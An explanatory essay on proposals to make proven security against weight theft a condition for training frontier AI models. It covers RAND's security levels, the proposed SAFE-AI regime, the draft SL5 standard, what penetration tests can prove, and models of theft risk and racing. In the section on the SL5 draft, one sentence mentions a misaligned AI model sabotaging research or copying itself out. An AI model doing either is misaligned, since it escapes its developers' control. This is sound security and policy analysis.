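# Security capability as a condition for training frontier AI models

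## What a security test for training frontier AI is

A security test for training frontier AI is a proposed legal rule that would require a company to show it can protect an AI model from theft before it may train one of the most capable models. The proposal grew out of a wider debate, which took hold in Washington in 2023, over whether governments should license AI developers much as they license airlines and drug makers. Supporters want to stop hostile states and criminals from gaining dangerous capabilities by copying a model's files. Opponents expect that only a few rich companies would pass, and some supporters expect this too and welcome it.

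RAND (2024) uses "frontier model" to mean a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. RAND is an American research organisation, and much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from its report on securing AI models, including a five-step scale of protection against theft.

### What a thief gets

An AI model begins as a very large set of random numbers. In a training run, the developer passes huge quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its output. The final numbers are the model's weights. A frontier training run does this at close to the largest scale anyone can afford, on thousands of specialised chips and often for months. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. *Certified Safe*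 (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, projected from the trend that training a single model would cost a billion dollars by 2027.

Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which a skilled person may be able to infer from the weights. Running a model costs little compared with training it. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For illustration, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens at that price. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to make one, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

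A thief who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. A developer that sells access through its own servers can monitor what users ask for, block some requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a copy running on someone else's machines. The thief can train the copy further until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall it. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could apply to obtain. Within a week, Anderljung and colleagues report, users had posted the weights on several websites. This was a leak in breach of the access terms, not a break-in, but it was just as permanent.

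A model worth stealing can exist well before training ends, because developers commonly save copies partway through. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a case in which a rival country steals a frontier system trained on a computing cluster with serious security holes. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent this, which is the main argument for applying a security condition at the start of training.

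The argument has two limits. First, RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer publishes them for anyone to download, so a security test could protect such open-weight models only before release. Second, a thief might also want the techniques and design know-how behind the models, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, but this knowledge can leave a company in a conversation or in an engineer's head. A test that covered only weights could therefore pass a developer whose methods were leaking steadily to competitors who could afford their own training runs.

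### RAND's five levels

RAND's team interviewed about thirty specialists, listed 38 ways to steal model weights (from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in), and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against one of those classes. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also meets all the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

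| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own staff | Central storage, software interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme |
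| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND defines the first four levels as systems that can "likely" thwart the attackers they are meant to stop. Its definition of SL5, the top level, is weaker and requires only that one could plausibly claim this of the system. RAND judged in mid-2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard meant to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres.

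RAND calls its security levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and leaves open which level any given model needs. A legislature that wrote "SL4" into a statute would therefore be using the scale as a test for permission to train, which RAND did not design it to be. The specialists RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 involve, but they disagreed about fundamentals at the upper levels, which deal with the attackers who are the strongest reason for having a test. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

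### How the test differs from other rules

An eligibility test is a condition that a developer must meet before it may train a frontier model. In a security test, inspectors and hired attackers examine the developer's defences, and training may begin only if those defences reach a set level.

A new company with fifty staff and ordinary office security might have enough money to rent chips for a frontier training run. A security test set at SL3 or above would prohibit it from starting, but most of the rules that lawmakers have discussed would allow the run.

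A coverage threshold only decides which developers a law applies to. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a regulatory framework that would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they would not need permission to train. Other developers would have no duties under the framework.

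A deployment licence is official permission to release a finished model. Anderljung and colleagues compare it with drug approval, where a company may develop a compound but not sell it until it has passed testing. Under such a licence, our fifty-person company could train its model, keep it for months on badly defended machines and meet the regulator only when it wanted customers. Smith describes a stricter variant, in which the licence depends on how securely the developer trained the model. That would give the company a reason to spend on security beforehand. But if the company neglected security anyway and the model was stolen, the regulator could only refuse to license a model that the thief already had.

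An industry certificate is weaker still. It is a statement, usually from a private body, that a company meets some standard, but it is voluntary, so a company without one breaks no law. Anderljung and colleagues consider such schemes useful groundwork but probably insufficient for frontier models.

The eligibility test would be one condition of a training licence, which is official permission to begin a run. *Certified Safe* gives the fullest sketch of such a licence, modelled on the American system for certifying aircraft types. Before a run above some large amount of computation, the developer would apply for a "Training Authorization", setting out the details of the model, a timetable and its estimates of how capability would progress. The regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. Approval before a product exists is less common than approval before sale, but it has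 precedents. Anderljung and colleagues cite the special certificates that experimental aircraft need for test flights, and the American programme that requires laboratories to register and submit to inspection before they may hold certain dangerous pathogens.

One design applies the condition to data centres instead of developers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed minimum cybersecurity standards for data centres that can efficiently produce frontier models (CNAS 2023). The fifty-person company might then meet much of the requirement by renting space in a compliant building, which would make the rule far easier on newcomers than one that examined each developer separately. The rule would also leave out most of what concerns the company's own staff and offices.

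### Few will pass, and few should pass

Discussions of the test often confuse the prediction that few developers will pass, because high security is expensive and hard, with the claim that few should pass. The second claim is based on the view that the world would be safer with few frontier developers and that the test is a good way to limit their number.

The main licensing proposals go no further than the first view, and they present it as a drawback. Smith warns that overbroad restrictions could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. Anderljung and colleagues want governments to subsidise and support smaller organisations, and they write that designers of regulation should actively combat its tendency to strengthen companies already at the frontier. *Certified Safe* comes closest to treating small numbers as useful, since it counts the small pool of models as a reason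 why approval would be practicable. But that pool is small because training costs so much, and the paper lists the burden on innovation among the problems to solve.

Suppose a shared secure facility, built with public money, let twenty developers reach SL4. Someone who wanted protection against theft and regretted excluding developers would call that a success. Someone who wanted few developers would have to call it a failure, and either raise the required security level or look for another policy. Both would need evidence that the required measures stop thieves, but the second person would also have to show that having fewer developers is itself safer, and justify the power that the remaining developers would gain.

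### From the 2023 proposals to the law in late 2026

The security condition entered the debate as one of several possible requirements for a licence. In 2023, Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggested that a licence to develop frontier models could require sufficient measures against theft and risk assessments before each new training run. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and warned that imposing it on the systems that existed then could be excessive.

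Jason Matheny, then RAND's chief executive, told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime. He spoke of guardrails around the models that companies were building and the computing power they used, but he asked for security guarantees "before they are deployed". His testimony therefore falls a little short of supporting a training test, though it is sometimes cited as support for one. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for licensing advanced AI models. By the following summer *Certified Safe* could list both senators, Matheny and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic as public supporters of some form of government approval.

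Little of this became law. *Certified Safe* observed in 2024 that any American firm could legally train any model, of any size, at any time. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that a robust regime for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation". Congress had still not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to frontier models, and according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* the order states explicitly that the arrangement authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. (Critics dispute how voluntary it is: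 Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) puts the objection in its title.)

Most of the bills before Congress regulate the release of models. Earlier legal work also concentrated on release. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), for example, examined how American courts might treat laws that require approval before a company releases a dangerous model. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before initial release for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by another 30 days. Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge halt a model's release or use in narrow cases of imminent catastrophe. Other proposals also cover development, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation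 In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks that apply to both development and deployment. With different parties controlling Congress and the White House, the law firm calls the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

As of mid-November 2026, no federal statute in the United States makes proven security a condition of training an AI model. The European Union, China and states such as California regulate AI developers under their own rules, which could include such a requirement.

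The proposals of 2023 and 2024 left largely open several questions that anyone enacting such a condition would have to deal with. One is whether it would reduce theft or mostly move valuable models into fewer places that are more tempting to thieves. Another is whether it would shut out careless developers or merely small ones. Someone also has to write the test and decide who has passed, and the people who know most about securing frontier models work for the companies that would take it. And if only a handful of companies may train the most capable systems, it is not obvious who outside them could still examine what they build.

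## How a developer would be tested, and what a pass would prove

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025), sketches three regimes for AI developers that suggest how a security test for training might run. It draws on American schemes that oblige private firms to protect dangerous or sensitive things, such as chemical plants, nuclear reactors, health records and payment cards. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The strictest regime, SAFE-AI, would be mandatory and would need a new act of Congress.

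### SAFE-AI, step by step

The regulator would be an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Department of Commerce. Congress would create it by giving legal powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now evaluates developers' models by voluntary agreement. The president would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate confirmation, to oversee major policy and enforcement decisions.

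Suppose the fifty-person company wants to begin its frontier run. It first registers the model through a secure portal, giving the type of model, the source of the computing power and an estimate of how much the run will use. That estimate, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), determines the company's tier.

| Computation used in training | Security the developer must have | How the institute checks |
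|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Baseline controls, plus protection against state attackers (roughly SL3 to SL4) | Regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
| 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | A security plan that meets the baseline controls (roughly SL3) | Yearly audits |
| Below 10^23 FLOP | Baseline controls | Registration; the developer certifies itself |

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and less than three hours to reach 10^23. The fifty-person company would probably land in the top tier. The bottom tier seems oddly strict, since a group training a tiny model would have to meet a baseline that RAND associates with stopping criminal syndicates.

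Regulators like computation as a yardstick because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, but it is a rough guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules keyed to training compute may quickly go out of date, and that capability increasingly comes from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. If better algorithms keep halving the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. A developer in the middle tier could then build an equally capable model, unless the board kept lowering the thresholds.

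The company next examines its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers for weaknesses, and writes a plan showing how it will meet the standards for its tier. Institute staff review the plan and then visit. They check the infrastructure and access controls, interview security staff, developers and executives, and compare their findings with the plan. Penetration testers from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency try to break in as an attacker would.

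Mitch and colleagues leave open whether the institute must approve the plan before the company may start training. An eligibility test requires approval first, so a legislator who wanted such a test would have to add that requirement.

After approval, the company must report any significant incident, such as an intrusion or the theft of data, within 72 hours of discovering it. Every quarter it reports lesser incidents, along with figures such as the time it took to detect and respond to them. Employees may report violations confidentially, and the law forbids retaliation.

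If an inspection found faults, the institute would set deadlines for repairing them, for example 30 days for a critical fault and 90 for a moderate one. A company that missed them would face fines. These would start at $100,000 for problems such as gaps in documentation, and at $10 million for systemic failure or wilful negligence, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem lasted. To protect small firms, total fines could not exceed a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors but no revenue would therefore face no fine. Its main reason to comply would be the institute's power to halt training or deployment until the faults were repaired.

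This testing requires inspectors, and the United States has a discouraging record of supplying them. HIPAA, the federal law on health data, covers more than a million organisations. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators enforcing it fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. The rules for chemical plants lapsed in 2023 when their statutory authority expired.

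Frontier AI ought to be easier to police because it has only about five developers. With so few to assess, government assessors might also be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a pre-release check on new models binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace.

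### Two weaker regimes

SecureAI, the second design, would work through federal purchasing. The White House budget office would require secure development of any AI model that federal agencies use, and developers that wanted to sell to agencies would apply for authorisation. The required level would depend on the data the model handles: up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law-enforcement data, and SL5 for secret and top-secret material. The developer would choose a private assessor from an accredited list, and the authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years. SecureAI's top level is higher than any in SAFE-AI, but it would bind only firms that wanted to handle secret or top-secret material.

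In the third design, an industry consortium called the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO) would write shared standards, send in outside auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary. If a member broke the rules, the consortium could revoke its certificate and publish the failure.

Mitch and colleagues rated these options, and a fourth in which companies regulate themselves with some government help.

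| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI (mandatory) | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI (federal use) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO (industry certificate) | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the pattern follows largely from how many firms each design would bind. There is little public data on how secure firms under the older regimes are, and Mitch and colleagues say they could not draw firm conclusions about which approach works best. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers. Regardless of the ratings, only SAFE-AI could serve as an eligibility test, because a developer could decline to join FASSO or to sell to the government and still go on training.

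### Naming the method or naming the result

A security rule can prescribe a method, such as a particular kind of encryption, or it can set a goal and let the firm decide how to meet it. The standard for payment cards is mostly prescriptive, which suits an industry where everyone handles the same sort of data. The rules for chemical plants set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, and let each site choose how to meet them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. Requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, but good locks and access checks on the building might be enough.

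Prescriptive rules are easier to understand and enforce, but firms may comply with them without thinking further about security. Outcome-based rules adapt better to new threats, but the firm needs people who can design and justify a security plan, and the regulator needs people who can tell a good plan from a bad one. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that security controls for AI can be so complex, and so dependent on the details of implementation, that effective general requirements are hard to write. It suggests drawing on the expertise of the national security community.

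SAFE-AI combines prescriptive and outcome-based requirements. Every developer would have to meet a baseline of prescribed measures, and those in the top tier would also have to achieve results, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching or copying the weights. A company seeking permission to train can check itself against the baseline before it spends anything on chips. But it can only predict whether it will achieve the results, and its right to train would depend on whether an official found that prediction convincing.

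### The draft standard for SL5

SAFE-AI leaves the detailed controls for others to write. The draft SL5 standard of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, is one example of such controls. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose participants, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, include decision-makers from AI developers, national security leaders, data-centre operators and chip providers. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

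The draft has 43 controls, adapted from a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue for high-security systems. Eleven cover networks and communications, nine cover the supply chain, five cover buying and building equipment, and five cover the integrity of software and chips. The remaining thirteen cover access, staff, buildings and management. Separate rules for facilities are based partly on the standards for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence.

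Together, they describe a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights sit in "enclaves", each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. Staff always enter in pairs, through double interlocking doors, and leave wireless devices outside. The rooms normally have no windows and are shielded to stop radio emissions from escaping.

A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave backs up the other protections. For example, two terabytes of weights would take about six months to leave at a cap of one megabit per second, and less than five hours at one gigabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the figure. Whatever it is, the cap protects large files much better than small ones, since a page of research notes would get out in a fraction of a second even at the slower rate.

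A developer that met all 43 controls would still fall short of SL5. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it omits most of the controls standard in high-security government systems, which later versions are to map. It also has no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, although many defences against spies would help. Some requirements also demand more than current technology can deliver. Developers would have to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, yet Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available screening insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

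Work began with the protections that take longest to put in place, because a developer cannot add them in a hurry. Builders put in shielding and power conditioning during construction. Chip designers have to include protections for memory and keys before they finalise a chip. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on the host computer's processor, and the commercial threat model leaves out physical attacks. Vetting staff takes an organisation of its own, and a private company cannot look into people's backgrounds as thoroughly as a government can, so the necessary checks may require new legal authority. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme of work on hardware, software, staff and facilities to make that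 level available if it becomes strategically important.

A law that required SL5 immediately would therefore effectively ban frontier training, for incumbents as well as entrants. With several years' notice, the requirement could serve as a test, provided that the chips and the vetting were ready in time.

### What inspections and attack tests can prove

Under the draft standard, a company's own security officer may certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, but experience in other industries suggests self-certification gives little.

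In the early years of HIPAA enforcement, officials relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When they began auditing a sample, they found widespread non-compliance, including many organisations that lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon's 2019 audit of contractors that had vouched for their own security found some without multifactor authentication, a measure RAND places at SL1. Mitch and colleagues conclude that self-assessment alone is not enough. Frontier developers are fewer and richer than doctors' practices or parts suppliers, so they may well do better, but they're also racing each other and have more to lose from admitting a fault.

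Independent audits remove much of this problem. An auditor can confirm that a control exists and that staff use it, but this doesn't show that the control would stop a capable thief. Auditors can get even these checks wrong. In the payment-card industry, researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, and firms with serious unresolved weaknesses received certificates.

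Attack tests come closer to what a regulator wants to know. Testers who get in have proved that a way in exists, but a failure to get in is weaker evidence of security than it looks, by an amount that can be calculated with simple mathematics.

If an attack of a given kind has probability p of succeeding, the chance that k independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is the upper limit on the success rate at 95 per cent confidence when all k attacks fail. If p were higher, k failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

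If five test attacks all fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The limit falls to 26 per cent after ten failed attacks, 14 per cent after twenty, and below 5 per cent after 59. The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but the tests alone cannot show that it is. Thieves can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 26 per cent chance of success, four independent attempts have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success.

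The calculation also overstates how much the tests prove. It assumes that the attacks are independent, but one team tends to try the same few routes each time. It also assumes that the testers are as good as the thieves. Ten testers working for a month put in ten person-months, while 1,000 thieves working for two years put in 24,000. Stopping the first group is almost no evidence that a developer could stop the second, and no regulator is going to spend $1 billion on a realistic rehearsal, let alone do it 59 times. Any large change to the developer's systems also makes the old results less relevant.

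Regulators could learn more from each test by examining the layers of defence separately. SL4 calls for four independent layers. Testers could start outside the first layer, then start again as if they had already passed it, and repeat this for each layer. If ten attacks failed at each layer, the upper limit on an attack's chance of success would be 26 per cent per layer, at 95 per cent confidence. The limit for getting through all four would be the product of the four, or about 0.5 per cent. Forty failed attacks on the whole system would only lower the limit to 7 per cent. However, confidence that all four limits hold would be about 81 per cent, and the multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, which they would not be if one administrator had keys to all of them.

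An inspector can check some defences without sampling. For example, they can measure the capacity of the cable leaving an enclave, which even a highly skilled attacker cannot exceed. This is a good reason for a test to favour physical limits over promises of vigilance, although a thief could still carry out a disk or find a channel that the inspector missed.

A pass at SL3, backed by audits and competent attack tests, would be fair evidence that a developer can hold off criminals and has closed the obvious security gaps. A pass at SL5 would rest mostly on expert judgement about the design. The test would be much better at identifying developers with bad security than at certifying excellent security, but identifying them could be enough to make the rule worth having.

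### Testing before the model exists

How much security a model needs depends on what it can do, which nobody knows for certain until it has been trained. A test at the start of training must therefore set the required level of security from an estimate of the model's capability. SAFE-AI bases this estimate on the amount of computation. *Certified Safe* would have the developer forecast the model's capability, for which the previous model in a series offers some guide. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer decide which capability thresholds call for SL5 protection, which makes sense in a voluntary standard but would be a large loophole in a compulsory one.

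A cautious regulator could require the highest security level for every run above the threshold. Developers would then bear enormous costs even for models that turned out to be harmless. The regulator could instead admit developers at SL3, have them evaluate the model at intervals during training, and require more protection if it showed dangerous abilities. But a developer cannot put up shielded buildings or redesign chips halfway through a run. Even under the Task Force's plan, switching on SL5 could take six months, which is longer than the 116 days in the earlier illustration. The developer would have to pause training and keep a dangerous, half-trained model on machines the regulator considered inadequately secured.

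The staged approach looks workable only if developers prepare the items with long lead times beforehand, whatever they expect the model to do. An initial readiness test could check that a developer has a suitable building, the right chips on order, vetted staff, and a written plan for the upgrade. Meeting it would cost less than full SL5, but the fifty-person company's office would still fall far short.

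A model can also become more dangerous after training, as developers refine it or connect it to better tools. A single pass at the start would not cover this added danger, so SAFE-AI follows it with audits and quarterly reports.

### When a licence is withdrawn

SAFE-AI would let the institute halt training or deployment, and SecureAI would let the government end a developer's federal work. Neither design settles what should happen to weights that already exist. This gap matters because a regulator would withdraw a licence for poor security just when the company's weights were most exposed, and stopping the company from making its next model would not protect them.

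The regulator could order the company to delete the weights, but they may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, so the company would surely fight the order in court and keep the files in the meantime. Inspectors would also have trouble confirming that no copy survived.

Moving the weights to a secure custodian, perhaps a government facility or a competitor with a better security rating, would preserve their value. But someone would have to transport them safely, and the custodian would become a more attractive target with every model it took in. The owner might also object to handing its most valuable property to a competitor.

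The simplest course is to leave the weights in place and keep the security duties in force after the developer loses its licence. Similarly, a nuclear plant that loses its licence still has fuel on site that somebody must guard. But a developer that can no longer train or sell may soon be unable to pay its security staff, which would be worse than letting a developer with mediocre security keep its licence. The law might therefore need to require a reserve fund in advance, or let the regulator suspend training while sales continue.

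*AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses chips and modules that would physically enforce custody of model weights, and suggests that this could support verifiable commitments about who may use a model and where. With such hardware, a regulator might eventually require the weights to stay locked unless the developer's licence is current. The lock would have to be in place before training began, and it would not protect a copy already stolen in readable form.

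## Whether fewer developers would mean less theft

People who want few developers to pass the test expect the small number itself to make theft less likely, because a company that never trains a frontier model has no frontier weights to lose.

### The case for keeping the number small

If ten developers hold equally capable models, a thief needs to steal from only one of them, so excellent security at nine cannot make up for mistakes at the tenth. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research described how China obtained many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by hacking some of the less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others.

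Frontier developers also seem to differ in how secure they are. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, guessed that in May 2025 most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were much lower.

Skilled security staff are also scarce. When Ladish worked on security at Anthropic in 2022, the team had two part-time people, and by early 2024 it had a few dozen. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a developer's total budget, so a company that paid for it voluntarily would fall behind competitors that did not. A compulsory test would remove that disadvantage regardless of the number of developers, but a few developers could more easily share specialists, custom hardware and building designs.

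Fewer developers would also be easier to inspect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governance can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. A regulator with forty qualified inspectors could keep thirteen at each of three developers, but only four at each of ten.

### The arithmetic of theft

Suppose each of n developers has the same chance p of losing its weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft that year is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 10 per cent, the chance is 65 per cent with ten developers and 27 per cent with three. On average, the first theft would come after about a year and a half with ten developers and nearly four years with three.

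Nobody knows the real value of p. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But five developers over three years make only fifteen developer-years, and if each developer had a 10 per cent chance of theft a year, there would still be about a one in five chance of no thefts in that time. There may also have been thefts that never became public. Ladish says most break-ins by states go undetected, and his evidence is that most of the targets in leaked American intelligence files never appear in public disclosures.

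Better security could achieve the same reduction without excluding anyone. If all ten developers cut their yearly risk from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would again be 27 per cent.

The formula's most misleading assumption is that every developer is equally careless. Suppose nine developers each have a 2 per cent risk of theft and the tenth has a 30 per cent risk. The chance of at least one theft is 42 per cent. Excluding the careless developer reduces it to 17 per cent, while excluding eight of the careful ones reduces it only to 31 per cent. This is a good argument for a test that identifies developers with weak security, but it gives little support to limiting the number of developers for its own sake.

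Thefts may not be independent, because developers buy the same chips and run much of the same software. Suppose that half of each developer's 10 per cent risk came from shared flaws that would expose all developers at once. The chance of at least one theft would then be 45 per cent with ten developers and 19 per cent with three. If all the risk were shared, the chance would be 10 per cent for any number of developers, so having fewer would not reduce it.

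Some models are also more worth stealing than others. A thief has little reason to steal the tenth-best developer's model if a better one is free to download. Excluding lagging developers therefore removes some targets that a serious thief would have ignored.

### Where the thieves would go

Restriction also changes what attackers do, because they can concentrate on the developers that remain. If that raised the yearly risk to about 30 per cent for each of the three, the chance of at least one theft in a year would return to 65 per cent, its level without the restriction.

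In a simple model, having fewer developers reduces the chance of theft only if thieves don't move all their effort to those that remain. Suppose thieves spend ten units of effort a year, one on each of ten developers, and each unit has a 10 per cent chance of resulting in a theft. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. If seven developers close and the thieves move all their effort to the other three, each of the three faces three and a third units, and its chance of avoiding theft falls from 90 per cent to 0.9^(10/3), or 70 per cent. The chance of at least one theft stays at 65 per cent because it depends only on total effort. If only half of the freed effort moved, that chance would fall to 50 per cent.

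Fewer developers would also let thieves concentrate their effort on each one. This helps them little where a second team of hackers mostly repeats the work of the first. But some break-ins, such as those that involve placing an agent on the staff or tampering with hardware before delivery, have no chance without a large investment. Thieves who split their resources among ten developers might fail at all of them, but succeed if they targeted only three.

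Criminals who look for easy victims may give up on AI once those victims are gone, because there are plenty of other companies to rob. States may instead turn to the developers that remain. Ladish describes leading states as able to compromise almost any target, but only with enough effort that they have to choose their targets. He suggests that SL4 might suffice for a company that is number 400 on China's list. One of only three companies permitted to train frontier models would be much nearer the top, so a rule that allows training at SL4 may make SL4 inadequate. But states probably concentrate on the best developers already, and if so, excluding the others would free little effort for attacks on those that remain. I know of no public data that shows how much effort would shift.

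### Fewer racers

Supporters of restriction also expect a small group of developers to take more care. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard mathematical model of this idea, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

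A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The parameter µ measures how much ability matters relative to skimping on safety in determining which team wins, so skimping is an effective way to win when µ is small.

Suppose no team knows its own or any other team's capability. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se, the difference to the team between winning and a rival winning. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When s is below 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with every added team.

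If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams are careful. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its level of care is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Importance of capability | Teams | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All known |
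|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (µ = 1) | 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Low (µ = 1) | 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| High (µ = 3) | 3 | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| High (µ = 3) | 10 | 40% | 50% | 53% |

Disaster is less likely with three teams than with ten in every case, but it is also less likely when teams know less about each other's progress. With µ at 1, four teams that know nothing about anyone's progress have a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while three that know everyone's progress have a 53 per cent chance. A test that required developers to register their training runs, or to meet to write standards, could show them each other's progress and so cancel some of the benefit of having fewer developers.

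Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. A weak team then wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. This hardly supports the case against restriction, because at this level of enmity ten teams are safer than three only when µ exceeds about 7.3, and by then the risk is about half a per cent with either number.

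In the model, even the excluded teams would gain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the expected payoff for each team when all capabilities are public. With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, each team gets 0.10 if ten teams race and 0.31 if three do. A team that dropped out while three others raced would get 0.23, more than twice its payoff in the ten-team race. This result depends on counting only the outcome of the race, not wages, profits or any power the winner acquires over everyone else.

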